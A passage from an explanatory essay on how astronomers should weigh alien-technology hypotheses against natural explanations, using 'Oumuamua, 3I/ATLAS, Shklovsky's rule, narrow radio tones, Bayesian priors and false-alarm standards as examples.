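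Siraj and Loeb (2021), in *The Mass Budget Necessary to Explain 'Oumuamua as a Nitrogen Iceberg*, replied that there isn't enough nitrogen. Only a thin layer of a Pluto-like body is nitrogen ice, so other stars would need an enormous number of these bodies to supply the fragments. Siraj and Loeb found, with 95 per cent confidence, that the bodies would contain more heavy elements than all the stars do. This is a serious objection, and Loeb notes that Seligman and Laughlin, who had proposed a hydrogen iceberg, also came to see serious difficulties with both hydrogen and nitrogen. But the objection depends on how common such objects are, which astronomers had to estimate from one detection. The ISSI team showed that the expected number of interstellar objects changes by many orders of magnitude depending on how much of the ejected material is in small pieces.

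The most promising model of 'Oumuamua's acceleration so far uses water ice. *Acceleration of 1I/'Oumuamua from radiolytically produced H2 in H2O ice* (Bergner and Seligman, 2023) starts from laboratory experiments in which radiation splits water molecules and leaves hydrogen trapped in the ice. Cosmic rays would do the same to the top few metres of a comet during a long journey between the stars. When the Sun warms the ice, its structure shifts and the hydrogen escapes, pushing the comet. Only a small object would get a noticeable push, because the outer metres of a large one are a tiny part of its mass. Hydrogen is so light that it would carry off little dust, though Bergner and Seligman admit that the missing dust is still an obstacle. Their model requires between a fifth and a third of the water to have turned into hydrogen, and experiments have produced yields in that range.

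Hoang and Loeb (2023), in *Implications of evaporative cooling by H2 for 1I/'Oumuamua*, objected that the escaping hydrogen would cool the ice, as sweat cools skin. They calculated that this would make the surface nine times colder and leave between a fifth and a ninth as much ice warm enough to release its hydrogen. They concluded that too little hydrogen would escape to provide the push. Bergner and Seligman had left out this cooling, so the objection needs an answer. But Hoang and Loeb assume that the surface never runs out of hydrogen. Their own figures imply that cooling at that rate would use up the hydrogen in the top metre in about a day, after which the surface would warm again. Neither calculation settles whether the model works.

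Astronomers can at least test Bergner and Seligman's model. It implies that other small comets from deep space should accelerate in the same way, with little or no visible activity, and the new Rubin Observatory in Chile should find some.

### Possible causes and probable ones

These replies are open to Cowie's objection that Loeb already accepts that a natural cause is possible. The ISSI team concluded that a natural origin could answer every question about the object, but listed its shape, rotation and home system as open questions. Cowie points out that the team's explanation of the gas requires about ten times less carbon dioxide than any known comet has. In his view, the team showed that a natural 'Oumuamua was possible, but not that it was likely. He allows that the team may have been too modest about its case.

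This seems right about the ISSI paper, but the alien hypothesis has the same weakness, because its defenders have also shown only that a sail is possible. A list of possible natural causes still has some value because their probabilities add up, and the chance of a natural cause nobody has thought of adds to the total. If five natural models each have a 2 per cent chance, and at most one can be true, nobody should believe any particular one, but there is a 10 per cent chance that one of them is true.

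Since Cowie wrote, astronomers have identified more natural objects that behave a little like 'Oumuamua. In *Two Distinct Populations of Dark Comets Delineated by Orbits and Sizes*, Seligman, Farnocchia and colleagues (2024) count 14 near-Earth objects that accelerate without visible dust, and more strongly than sunlight could explain for ordinary rock. They think escaping gas is the likely cause. If they are right, Loeb's rule that an unexplained push without a tail indicates a thin artifact would wrongly pick out these objects too. The resemblance is limited, because their accelerations are at least hundreds of times weaker than 'Oumuamua's. *Strong Nongravitational Accelerations and the Potential for Misidentification of Near-Earth Objects* (2024) still describes the cause of 'Oumuamua's acceleration as unclear.

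### An artifact and a solar sail

Ćirković accuses both Loeb and Cowie of coming close to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Likewise, 'Oumuamua cannot be more likely to be an alien sail than an alien artifact, because every alien sail is also an alien artifact.

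Ćirković thinks that the idea of 'Oumuamua as a light sail appeals to us because humans are planning to build such sails. Loeb has admitted that he was influenced by his work for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send small sails to a nearby star. Yet the average Earth-like planet is nearly 2 billion years older than ours, so any aliens are probably far ahead of us. It would be a strange coincidence if the first alien object we found were something we could make within 50 years.

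The objection to the choice of a sail is fair, but Loeb didn't clearly commit the fallacy. He says that a sail would explain the acceleration and an unspecified artifact would not, which is different from saying that the sail is more probable than the artifact. By the time of the interview, he had also retreated to the weaker claim that the object had a large area for its mass, as 2020 SO did.

A hypothesis predicts an observation if the opposite result would have counted against it, and only accommodates the observation if it could have explained the opposite result just as easily. A thin sheet without ice must have no tail, keep a fairly steady spin and feel a push that weakens with the square of the distance. The alien hypothesis therefore predicts these features of 'Oumuamua in this sense, although they were already known when Bialy and Loeb wrote. It also implies a flat shape, and in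 2019 Sergey Mashchenko found that a pancake fitted the changes in brightness better than a cigar, with a probability of about 91 per cent. This was perhaps the hypothesis's best success, although other astronomers had already suggested a pancake.

These predictions, however, follow from the object being thin, and would be the same if a natural process had made it. The features that would depend on its builders are all explained only after the fact. Loeb suggests that 'Oumuamua was nearly at rest among the stars because it was a navigation buoy or a relay station, or because its makers wanted to hide where it came from. If it had been moving fast, he could have said that it was travelling somewhere. Cowie makes the same point about the acceleration. If a new analysis showed it weakening with the cube of the distance, that would rule out a sail, but the case for aliens would be no weaker.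 It might even look stronger, because the object would be harder to explain.

### 3I/ATLAS

The second interstellar object, 2I/Borisov, was an ordinary comet. Loeb said this made 'Oumuamua stand out more, like a plastic bottle on a beach of rocks. ATLAS, a network of telescopes that watches for asteroids that could hit the Earth, discovered the third, 3I/ATLAS, on 1 July 2025. That month, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) explored the idea that it was a spacecraft, possibly a hostile one, in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and wrote that the object was by far most likely to be natural, probably a comet.

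Their most striking figure was a probability of 0.005 per cent that an object on this path would pass so close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. To get it, they calculated how often each planet would be at least as near to the right part of its orbit, and multiplied the results:

5.53% × 3.97% × 2.20% ≈ 0.005%

Nobody had singled out these three planets beforehand, and there are 56 ways to choose three planets out of eight. Fisher's method also raises the probability to about 0.3 per cent. The object did not pass especially close to Venus. It came within 0.65 au, while the Earth comes within about 0.3 au of Venus every 19 months. It stayed far from the Earth, the one planet known to have a civilisation, which Hibberd and colleagues explained as concealment.

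Their paper lists nine considerations in favour of the alien hypothesis. Several overlap, and the table combines them into six.

| Feature listed in July 2025 | Did the alien hypothesis predict it? | What later observations showed |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit within 5° of the planets' plane, but in the opposite direction (0.2%) | No; a craft going the other way could stop at a planet more easily | Still true |
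| Too big to be a stray asteroid | No; the hypothesis implies no particular size | A much smaller solid body, surrounded by dust |
| No sign of escaping gas | Weakly; a craft could imitate a comet | Plenty of gas |
| Close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter (0.005%), so little fuel needed to reach Mars or Jupiter | Only for a craft that meant to visit them | No sign of a visit |
| Behind the Sun, as seen from the Earth, at its closest approach to the Sun (7%), the best place to brake | Only for a craft that meant to brake in secret | It did not brake |
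| Came from a crowded part of the sky, which delayed its discovery | Only for a craft that meant to hide | Still true |

The alien hypothesis could have been made to fit an orbit in either direction. Hibberd and colleagues counted the backward motion of 3I/ATLAS in its favour, because it made the object very hard for humans to intercept. But it also meant that the object met the planets nearly head-on, at about 66 kilometres a second in Jupiter's case, which would make stopping difficult. If it had been travelling in the same direction as the planets, they could have cited the ease of stopping instead.

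Better data could overturn only two of the claimed features of 3I/ATLAS, its large size and its lack of gas, and soon did. Hubble images from July 2025 showed a dust cloud around a solid body at most about 5.6 kilometres across. Supporters of the alien hypothesis had cited 20 kilometres, an estimate that assumed a bare asteroid. In August the James Webb Space Telescope found gas around the body, mostly carbon dioxide with some water and carbon monoxide. *The Loeb Scale* (2025), an August paper proposing a scale for rating such objects, still gave the missing gas as one reason for placing 3I/ATLAS at Level 4.

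Even then, a determined defender could have argued that the craft was disguised as a comet. Hibberd and colleagues mention Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which a human spaceship enters an alien system hidden this way, with a crust of ice and jets of gas. If a craft could look like either a bare rock or a comet, neither appearance is evidence of a craft.

To their credit, Hibberd and colleagues also made predictions that could fail. They wrote that a craft or probe sent to intercept the Earth would arrive between 21 November and 5 December 2025, but none came. They also calculated the push that 3I/ATLAS would need to reach Jupiter, about 1.2 millimetres per second squared at 1 au, more than 200 times what 'Oumuamua had. The push astronomers measured was at most a few per cent of that and was consistent with escaping gas. Hibberd and colleagues had said that any significant extra acceleration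 would be "a huge find", but that test was too broad, because active comets accelerate too and only the size of the push could distinguish a craft from a comet.

Spacecraft also observed 3I/ATLAS as it passed behind the Sun. Those orbiting Mars photographed it in early October 2025, and solar observatories in space followed it around its closest approach to the Sun on 29 October. They saw a brightening comet and no manoeuvre. Breakthrough Listen then searched for narrow radio signals with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) reports no credible signals from the object, in agreement with earlier searches. The lack of signals is modest evidence by itself, because a craft could stay silent.

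Loeb kept adding to the list of anomalies during the autumn. One was that 3I/ATLAS had come from within about 9 degrees of the direction of the Wow! signal. A random direction would be that close about 0.6 per cent of the time, but Loeb could have compared it with many other famous places in the sky, and the chance of a match that close to at least one of them was higher. No version of the alien hypothesis had implied that the next interstellar visitor would come from there.

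*When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (April 2026) treats the cometary activity of 3I/ATLAS as established and describes its mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same elements) as unusual. The mix suggests that the comet formed somewhere very cold and far from its star. The paper also warns that a Level 4 rating is not a probability that an object is artificial. The comet passed Jupiter in March 2026 without stopping, and by December it was farther from the Sun than Saturn is.

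## Is it also a mistake to assume that everything is natural?

Every possible sign of alien technology whose cause astronomers have established turned out to have nothing to do with aliens. A cautious astronomer may therefore treat each new one as natural, meaning anything other than alien technology, until somebody shows otherwise. This avoids mistaking a gap in our knowledge for evidence of aliens, but an astronomer who applied the rule too rigidly could observe real alien technology and never recognise it.

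### Shklovsky's rule

The rule that every object must be assumed natural until proven otherwise is associated with Iosif Shklovsky, the Soviet astrophysicist who had held the 1965 press conference about CTA-102 with Kardashev. *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (Gindilis and Gurvits, 2019) describes his 1962 book, *Universe, Life, Intelligence*, as a founding work of Soviet SETI. Shklovsky argued for the rule in September 1971 at a conference in Byurakan, Armenia. The participants discussed traces of alien engineering as well as signals, according to Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory's *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. In the proceedings, Freeman Dyson supported the rule, which he called "Shklovsky's dictum". Carl Sagan called extraterrestrial intelligence "the explanation of last resort, when all else fails".

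Dyson's statement lets good evidence of technology end the presumption, while Sagan's requires astronomers to run out of other explanations first. The astronomer Iván Almár objected that nobody can tell when they have. The philosopher Clément Vidal quotes this objection in *The Beginning and the End*, along with a similar one from the SETI researcher Vladimir Rubtsov. Rubtsov pointed out that when a natural explanation fails, astronomers normally replace it with another natural explanation, so they never reach the alien hypothesis.

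Wright and colleagues criticise a stronger assumption, that technology never causes anything we observe in the sky. They call it "patently logically invalid" because it takes for granted that aliens have no detectable effect on the universe, which is the question SETI is trying to answer. An astronomer who studies star formation can reasonably work on that assumption, but nobody can use it to argue that there are no aliens. The assumption gives the alien hypothesis prior odds of zero. Zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero, so even a decoded message would make no difference.

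Shklovsky's rule doesn't require a prior of zero for alien technology. But if its followers never admit that the other explanations have failed, the effect is the same.

### Explaining anything away

Assuming that everything unexplained is natural is also a mistake, which Vidal calls "naturality-of-the-gaps". It produces false negatives, in which we miss aliens that are really there. Vidal calls the opposite mistake, aliens of the gaps, "artificiality-of-the-gaps", and it produces false positives.

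Nobody knows of a false negative involving aliens, so Vidal gives an example involving humans. In 1989 astronomers detected rapid pulses that seemed to come from the remains of supernova 1987A, an exploded star, and concluded they had found a pulsar. The pulses were human interference, so the astronomers had mistaken a technological signal for a natural one, even though they knew human transmitters are everywhere.

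Ćirković quotes the philosopher Lewis White Beck's 1971 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Beck said he could not take seriously the idea of discovering aliens through objects such as Dyson spheres. He thought Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simpler explanation, would always tempt us to explain alien artifacts as natural, and that only an intelligible signal could make an artificial origin seem simple enough.

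The case of 2020 SO, a stray rocket booster, partly supports Beck. Astronomers recognised it as an artifact without receiving any signal from it, but they already knew that people launch rockets. A signal showing that aliens lived nearby would likewise raise the prior probability that a warm star has a Dyson sphere.

Stanisław Lem described a similar problem in his novel *Fiasco*. Its future astronomers have so many theories that they can explain every emission they observe without supposing that anyone sent it. The more theories they have, the harder it is to show that a signal is deliberate. Ćirković pairs this with a remark by the astronomer Malcolm Longair, who wrote in a 2008 book on galaxy formation that "there is no limit to the ingenuity of astronomers" in reconciling theory with observation. Longair added that reconciling them gets easier as a model gains more adjustable parameters.

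A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any five measurements, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve is right. Similarly, suppose a natural model could have matched any of a thousand different patterns of starlight equally well. It then gave the observed pattern a probability of only 1 in 1,000. An alien hypothesis that could have matched the same thousand patterns equally well gave it the same probability, so the observation doesn't favour either. A model this flexible shows that a natural cause is possible, but that isn't enough to settle the question.

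Lem's worry doesn't apply to every theory, so it is compatible with Cowie's advice that people who hope to find alien technology should want astronomers to learn more about nature. With a well-tested theory, we also know what nature can't do. A radio tone a few hertz wide is such good evidence of a transmitter because physicists understand gases. A theory that its supporters adjust after every surprise rules out nothing, so it makes artificial signals harder to recognise.

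Ćirković thinks that enthusiasts and opponents of SETI have both neglected the question of how we would recognize alien technology. The enthusiasts expect to know it when they see it, as the US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart said of obscenity in 1964. The opponents expect that a non-alien explanation will always turn up. Neither group therefore has much reason to look for an answer.

*Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026) traces the bias further back, to theories about which places are habitable and what life looks like. Because we know only life on Earth, we search for things that resemble it. This is a good reason to search more widely, but we would still need just as much evidence to accept what we find.

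### The blank cheque

In *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Cowie raises an objection to his own view. If critics of Loeb can always appeal to a natural cause that nobody has thought of, it seems that no observation could prove them wrong. He accepts that critics have this freedom to some degree but thinks it is reasonable, because scientists have often found natural explanations for things they couldn't explain at first. His examples include Saturn's moon Pan and the Martian meteorite ALH84001. He adds that natural explanations can still turn out to be wrong, and that we shouldn't always prefer any natural explanation to any alternative.

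The strength of this argument depends on which cases we count. Of twelve well-known candidates, only five are settled: the canals of Mars, CTA-102, the first pulsar, BLC1 and 3I/ATLAS. All five had non-alien causes. Astronomers have partly explained fast radio bursts, Boyajian's Star and the Project Hephaistos stars. The Wow! signal, 'Oumuamua, the K2-155 tone and the Palomar flashes are still open.

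Someone else might count every narrow tone in the search that found BLC1, which gives 4,172,702 cases and no aliens. Laplace worked out a rule for estimating a probability from a record like this. If something has not happened in n cases, and every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the probability that it will happen in the next case is

1 / (n + 2)

This gives 1 in 7 for the five settled candidates and about 1 in 4 million for the tones. Neither is a good estimate for the next anomaly, because five cases are too few and most of the tones were routine interference that nobody would have called a candidate. The result never reaches zero, though, however large n becomes. So "it has never been aliens" is a reason for a low prior, but not for a prior of zero.

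Another weakness of the record is that investigators usually settle a case by finding a non-alien cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that silent alien machines caused two of 100 candidates and that investigators have explained 90 of the other 98. The record then shows 90 explained cases, none of them alien, and ten unexplained ones. It would look the same if aliens had caused none of the 100 and investigators had explained 90. We therefore can't tell from the explained cases whether aliens caused any of the unexplained ones.

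They do support the more modest claim that Cowie needs, which is that unexplained things are often explained later. This is partly because candidates are often the outliers that any large sample contains, as *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* explains. If chance or an error made an ordinary object look strange, better data will often show that it is ordinary.

Lane (2025) makes a similar argument about UFOs in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, claiming that the natural or human causes of most reports don't count against the hypothesis that aliens are active on Earth. He is right that people would report balloons and bright planets whether or not there were also alien craft in the sky. However, these reports show how often witnesses mistake ordinary things for strange ones. The more often they do, the weaker the evidence from each unexplained report.

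### Is alien technology hiding in plain sight?

Astronomers may already have recorded alien technology and misunderstood it. Vidal quotes the Soviet astrophysicist Viktory Shvartsman, who was convinced that the catalogues of radio and optical sources already contained plenty of artificial ones.

Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist, considers this possibility in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*. He quotes the passage from *Fiasco* and agrees that astronomers should perhaps re-examine some of their interpretations. But he doubts that misinterpretation explains why we have seen no aliens. He thinks we would immediately recognise many alien activities as artificial, and that some aliens may want to be found. He adds that we couldn't have missed aliens settling on Earth in the distant past, because they would have interrupted our evolutionary history.

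The point about Earth is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on recognising anything through a telescope. The claim that we would recognise alien activity at once is close to the assumption that Ćirković criticises. Crawford's reasons also have much more to do with whether we are overlooking a great deal of visible alien activity than with whether one particular odd star is artificial.

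### Free proposals and equal odds

Researchers can avoid both errors by freely proposing alien hypotheses along with ways to test them. Wright advises searchers to decide before they start what evidence would be enough to claim a detection, and to have follow-up observations ready for anything interesting. Fixing the standard in advance stops enthusiasts from lowering it for an exciting candidate and sceptics from raising it for one that keeps passing its tests.

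Even a hypothesis that seems untestable, such as that aliens are deliberately hiding from us, may have a test. Such aliens could presumably disguise their signals and clear away their probes, but they might be unable to stop tiny fragments of their machines, perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre across, from drifting between the stars. Crawford, following a suggestion by Alexey Arkhipov, proposes searching the soil of the Moon and planets for specks of unusual alloys. These specks should be more common if there have been more spacefaring civilisations.

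This policy also allows alien hypotheses about objects that astronomers think they already understand. Vidal has proposed that some stars that pull gas from a companion star may be living things feeding on it, and he offers a prize for confirming or refuting the idea. Wright says that such hypotheses can be hard to test and that many people will find the reasons for them unpersuasive. But he sees some merit in well-grounded work of this kind, since nobody would want to miss a technosignature by mistaking it for something natural.

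Vidal and Rubtsov want researchers to give natural and artificial explanations equal attention. Rubtsov would do this only for objects that have already met some preliminary criteria, which keeps the work manageable. In his 2021 paper on 'Oumuamua, Loeb argues that an artificial origin must be considered because all the natural models involve kinds of object nobody has seen before and have major quantitative shortcomings. He also rates an alien origin as at least as likely as a nitrogen or hydrogen iceberg, so he is in effect asking for equal prior odds as well as equal attention.

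Loeb is right that a hydrogen iceberg needs a prior just as an alien sail does, and that critics should not treat it as the safe option merely because it is natural. But "equal" priors depend on how the models are counted. His paper lists four natural models: the dust clump, the two icebergs and a fragment of a larger body torn apart by gravity. If "natural" and "artificial" get equal shares, the probability of aliens is 1/2. If the four natural models and one artificial model get equal shares, it is 1/5. If a working probe and a piece of debris count as separate artificial models, it is 2/6, or 1/3.

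The record of past candidates, weak as it is, also counts against even odds. Suppose that each of the five settled candidates had an even chance of being alien, and that investigators could have recognised either answer. The probability that all five would turn out not to be alien is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

If each of the five had a 10 per cent chance of being alien, the probability that none was alien would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. So the record gives some reason to reject a prior of 1/2, but almost none to reject a prior of 1/10. Any case for a much lower prior has to rest mainly on other considerations, such as how rare technological life may be.

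### What each policy costs

Always assuming a natural cause saves telescope time and protects reputations. Vidal, who opposes this rule, concedes that it may have been necessary to establish SETI as a science distinct from the study of UFOs. But the rule can also make astronomers miss discoveries. Nobody can count these, because an alien artifact misclassified as natural would look like any other catalogue entry.

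Astronomers have some idea of the harm in wrongly dismissing an observation, because they have nearly dismissed real natural phenomena. Perytons, a form of radio interference, cast doubt on the first reported fast radio burst for about four years because the burst resembled them.

Wrongly assuming that something is natural does more harm when the event is brief. Astronomers can look at a star again in ten years, but a signal that lasts 72 seconds may never come back, so they have more reason to follow up a strange signal immediately than a strange star.

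Testing alien hypotheses takes time. BLC1 alone needed more than 60 hours of repeat observations, which found nothing. Suppose each candidate takes 60 hours to test and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being alien. Finding one alien source would then take, on average,

60 × 100,000 = 6,000,000 hours

That is nearly 700 years on one telescope, observing day and night. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would take about seven years. So even someone who is glad to test alien hypotheses has to consider the prior probability, and should start with the tests that need the fewest resources. For BLC1, the decisive evidence was already in the original recordings.

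Tests are less wasteful if they also teach astronomers something else, as the observations of Boyajian's Star did when they revealed fine dust. Dyson's first law of SETI investigations was that a search should give interesting results even when it finds no aliens. He was thinking of the Viking missions, which NASA had advertised as a definitive test for life on Mars. He wrote that when they found none, further exploration of Mars was set back by 20 years. Drake found constant negative results discouraging and suggested that searchers spend about half their time on conventional research. Wright warns against taking this too far, because most radio searches are worth doing even though they produce little data useful for anything else.

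If astronomers gave aliens even odds of explaining every anomaly, every unexplained object would justify a great deal of telescope time. They would also lose credibility, as they would by announcing aliens without testing the idea. Wright fears that if SETI means asking "is it aliens?" about everything odd, experts in other fields will stay away to avoid "crying wolf". These experts are the most likely to know of an ordinary explanation, so false alarms would last longer and do more damage without them. Wright thinks even sceptics might join if SETI became known for carefully measuring what is *not* out there, as dark matter searches do.

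False alarms have usually been easier to correct than missed discoveries would be. Critics began looking for background galaxies behind Project Hephaistos stars within weeks, and astronomers found the first one within about a year. Critics don't check an object this way when everyone believes it is natural. Astronomers can reduce the risk of missing a discovery with little effort by keeping the original data and recording an unexplained object as unexplained, as Lacki and colleagues did in their catalogue for Breakthrough Listen.

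## What evidence would justify saying that something is artificial?

Ruling out known causes cannot show that an unexplained object is artificial, because nobody has a complete list of causes. Astronomers also need positive evidence, meaning a feature that technology would be likely to produce and other causes rarely or never would. Such a feature gives a large value of L, the Bayes factor for aliens against undiscovered processes, so it can raise the odds above the limit that Kipping and Wright found for an anomaly that is merely unexplained.

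### A very narrow radio tone

Numbers show why physicists don't expect nature to make very narrow tones. Suppose a telescope picks up a tone 4 hertz wide at hydrogen's frequency of 1,420 megahertz. By the Doppler effect, gas moving at speed v shifts the frequency by a fraction v/c, where c is the speed of light. For a gas to produce so narrow a tone, the speeds of its atoms could differ by no more than about

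c × 4 / 1,420,000,000 ≈ 0.8 metres per second

For a hydrogen cloud to emit a radio signal only a few hertz wide, its atoms would have to move slower than walking pace. At 100 degrees above absolute zero, they move at roughly a kilometre a second. To slow them down enough, the cloud would have to be about a hundred-thousandth of a degree above absolute zero, but radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps nearly all gas in space above 2.7 degrees. The narrowest natural lines come from masers, clouds that amplify radio waves much as a laser amplifies light, and even those are hundreds of hertz wide.

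A narrow tone is positive evidence of a transmitter because engineers have a good reason to make narrow tones. As Wright explains, a small transmitter can't outshine its star across all frequencies, but it can stand out by concentrating its power in a very narrow range.

Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, say that a radio signal about a hertz wide can only be technological, leaving only the question of whose technology it is. Human transmitters make narrow tones too, so narrowness barely helps distinguish alien from human transmitters (its Bayes factor is about 1). Evidence against a human source has to come from other features. For example, the signal might stay at one point among the stars as the Earth turns, and observatories on different continents might receive it at the same time.

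A drift in a signal's frequency is weaker evidence than it seems. Sheikh and colleagues wrote that a drift matching the motion of a target's planets would support an interstellar origin, but that a mismatch would not rule one out, because the senders might adjust their frequency to cancel the effect of their own motion. The more readily searchers excuse a mismatch, the weaker the evidence a match provides. The signal BLC1 drifted at about the right rate for a planet of Proxima Centauri, but it was interference.

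### A message, and a way to measure one

A message that people could decode would be better evidence still, if astronomers could rule out a hoax. But a message may be hard to recognise, because the more information a sender packs into a signal, the more it resembles random noise (Wright, Cartier and colleagues, 2015, *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV*). A beacon, a simple signal meant to be found, would be easier to recognise because it would vary more than a steady source and less than noise.

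"The Signatures and Information Content of Transiting Megastructures" proposes a measure of a signal's information content called M, which is 0 for a signal that never changes and 1 for one that looks completely random. The paper tests M on dips in starlight, using Luc Arnold's idea that aliens might put a row of giant objects in orbit as a beacon. In the paper's version, the objects block light in the repeating proportions 1, 2, 3 and 5, which is 1 followed by the first three prime numbers.

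A simplified calculation shows how M works. Suppose that a telescope can tell apart N different depths of dip, and that a star's dips use n of them equally often. The relative entropy K, which measures how far the dips are from being spread evenly over every possible depth, is then

K = ln(N / n)

If N is 100, an ordinary planet always causes the same dip, so n is 1 and K is ln 100, or 4.61. Dips of completely random depth use all 100 values, so K is 0. Arnold's beacon uses four, so K is ln 25, or 3.22. M is the distance from the ordinary planet as a share of the whole range:

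M = (4.61 − 3.22) / (4.61 − 0) ≈ 0.30

With a poorer telescope that can distinguish only five depths, the ordinary planet has K = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and the beacon has K = ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22. The beacon's M is then (1.61 − 0.22) / 1.61 ≈ 0.86. The beacon now looks almost random because it uses four of the five depths.

Wright and colleagues found the same effect with more realistic data. At high precision, an ordinary planet, Kepler-5b, scored 0.02 and a simulated beacon scored 0.49. The star KIC 12557548, whose dips vary irregularly and probably come from an evaporating planet, scored 0.92 when they treated its measurements as equally precise. At the precision Kepler achieved for that star, the star scored 0.70 and the beacon 0.88, so the beacon looked more random than the star. They could still separate the two with a version of M based on how regularly the pattern repeated, on which the beacon scored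 0.23 and the star 0.51.

M measures how complicated a signal is, not whether someone made it. A natural process that switched between a few fixed levels would also get a middling score. The particular pattern would be better evidence, because people who want to be noticed have a reason to choose 1, 2, 3 and 5, while dust cannot choose a pattern.

Structures that carry no message can also have telltale features. The same paper lists ten ways dips caused by a megastructure might differ from those caused by a planet, with natural causes that could imitate each one. For instance, starlight would push a very thin sheet outwards and slow its orbit, so astronomers who took it for a planet would calculate too low a density for the star. For a sheet weighing 80 grams per square metre around a star like the Sun, the error would be about 1 per cent. However, at least seven other effects can make the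 calculated density wrong, including elongated orbits and dark spots on the star. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend paying special attention to objects with more than one of the ten features.

### Which signs are ambiguous?

Sheikh (2019), in *Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches*, set out nine ways to compare searches. Four are practical: whether existing telescopes can do the search, what it costs, what else it might discover, and how strongly the sign would stand out. The others concern the technology itself:

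- duration, or how long the sign would last
- ambiguity, or how easily people could mistake it for a natural phenomenon
- extrapolation, or how far it goes beyond human technology
- inevitability, or how likely it is that any technological species would produce it
- information, or how much we could learn from it

Sheikh gives radio and laser signals a perfect score for being unambiguous. Waste heat scores poorly because warm dust looks much the same. An artifact in the Solar System scores well because a spacecraft could examine it, although damage over time might leave some doubt.

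No kind of sign does well on every criterion. Anyone who uses a lot of energy almost inevitably produces waste heat, but waste heat is ambiguous and carries little information. A radio message could be unambiguous and carry a lot of information, but someone has to decide to send it. Vidal and colleagues note that researchers would rate the same search differently and disagree about how much each criterion matters.

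Radio gets a perfect score because Sheikh's definition covers confusion with nature but not with human technology. Two years later, Sheikh led the investigation that traced BLC1 to human electronics. A searcher estimating how often a method will raise false alarms should count both kinds of confusion.

### The comparison with intelligent design

Intelligent design is the view that some features of living things show that an intelligent being designed them. Its advocates often cite SETI as a precedent. They argue that if an astronomer may infer an intelligent sender from a radio signal, a biologist may infer a designer from a living cell.

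The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski gave this argument its best-known form in *The Design Inference* (1998). He proposed that we first ask whether a law of nature explains an event, and then whether chance does. If neither does, and the event also fits a pattern that we can describe independently of it, we should infer design. He has illustrated this with the film *Contact*, in which astronomers receive a signal that counts out the prime numbers from 2 to 101 in more than 1,100 beats and pauses. If each beat or pause were random, like a coin toss, the probability of getting that sequence would be less than

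(1/2)¹¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 10³³¹

Dembski's limit for what chance can explain is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, so the signal easily passes his test.

Seth Shostak replied in a 2005 article that SETI researchers look for a simple, steady tone, not a complicated signal. They would call such a tone artificial because no known natural process produces one. This is a fair account of what radio searchers do, but most of them would also accept the prime numbers in *Contact* as artificial. An advocate of design can therefore still ask why that inference is sound if the inference that cells were designed is not.

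The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that evidence supports a design hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable than its rivals do, so we have to say what the designer would be likely to produce. We can do this for a watch because we know a lot about human watchmakers, but nobody has independent grounds for saying what a designer of life would want or be able to do. Assuming that the designer wanted animals to have eyes doesn't help if the only reason for assuming so is that animals have eyes.

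The alien in *Contact* does better on this test, though not perfectly. Anyone who builds a radio transmitter needs arithmetic, and anyone who wants to be noticed has a reason to send something that nature doesn't. These are guesses about aliens, but people made them before there was any such signal to explain. Cocconi and Morrison suggested in 1959 that a message might begin with pulses counting out small prime numbers. Even if only one alien transmitter in a million did this, the signal would be far more probable if aliens were transmitting than by chance.

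Sober, with Branden Fitelson and Christopher Stephens, also criticised the structure of Dembski's test. Someone using the test infers design by rejecting law and chance, without estimating how probable the event would be if someone had designed it. This argument by elimination can fail because the true cause may be a law nobody has discovered. In December 1967, no known law explained the pulses that Jocelyn Bell had found, and they were too regular to be due to chance. Anyone who applied the test without allowing for an unknown law would have concluded that somebody designed the first pulsar discovered.

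Living things are a worse case for the test because evolution is already a well-supported explanation for them. But Sober's requirement applies equally to someone who attributes a strange star to aliens without saying what the aliens are doing there. SETI searchers avoid this problem only when their hypotheses are specific enough that evidence could show them to be wrong.

### Standards for accepting a claim

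Wright's advice to set the standard of evidence before a search begins has a numerical side, because the standard must allow for the size of the search. Suppose that searchers will examine 4 million tones and want at most a 1 per cent chance that any false alarm will pass their tests. Each tone may then have a false-alarm probability of no more than about

0.01 / 4,000,000 = 1 in 400 million

A search of this size should produce about four one-in-a-million results by chance, so finding one is less impressive than it sounds.

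Independent confirmation means repeating the observation in a way that would not repeat any mistake in the first. Analysing the same recording again can catch a software error but not interference in the recording, so a second telescope should be far from the first.

Sheikh and colleagues turned the steps of their BLC1 investigation into a list of ten checks for narrow signals. Four involve looking for similar signals on other days or at other frequencies. Signals like these revealed that BLC1 was interference. Observing the target again comes last, although searchers can do it sooner if it takes few resources.

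Earlier programmes had relied heavily on repeat observations, which could not settle the origin of BLC1. Finding similar signals from Earth is also a better reason to reject a candidate than saying it must have an ordinary cause.

Wright warns that the first real evidence may be a "Huh? Signal" that is hard to understand, rather than another "Wow!". He thinks scientists might take years or decades after the first announcement to agree that it was alien technology. Until then, the observation would remain unexplained while the case for technology grew stronger or weaker, and researchers would have to explain that to the public without claiming too much or dismissing it too soon.

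### What the scales measure

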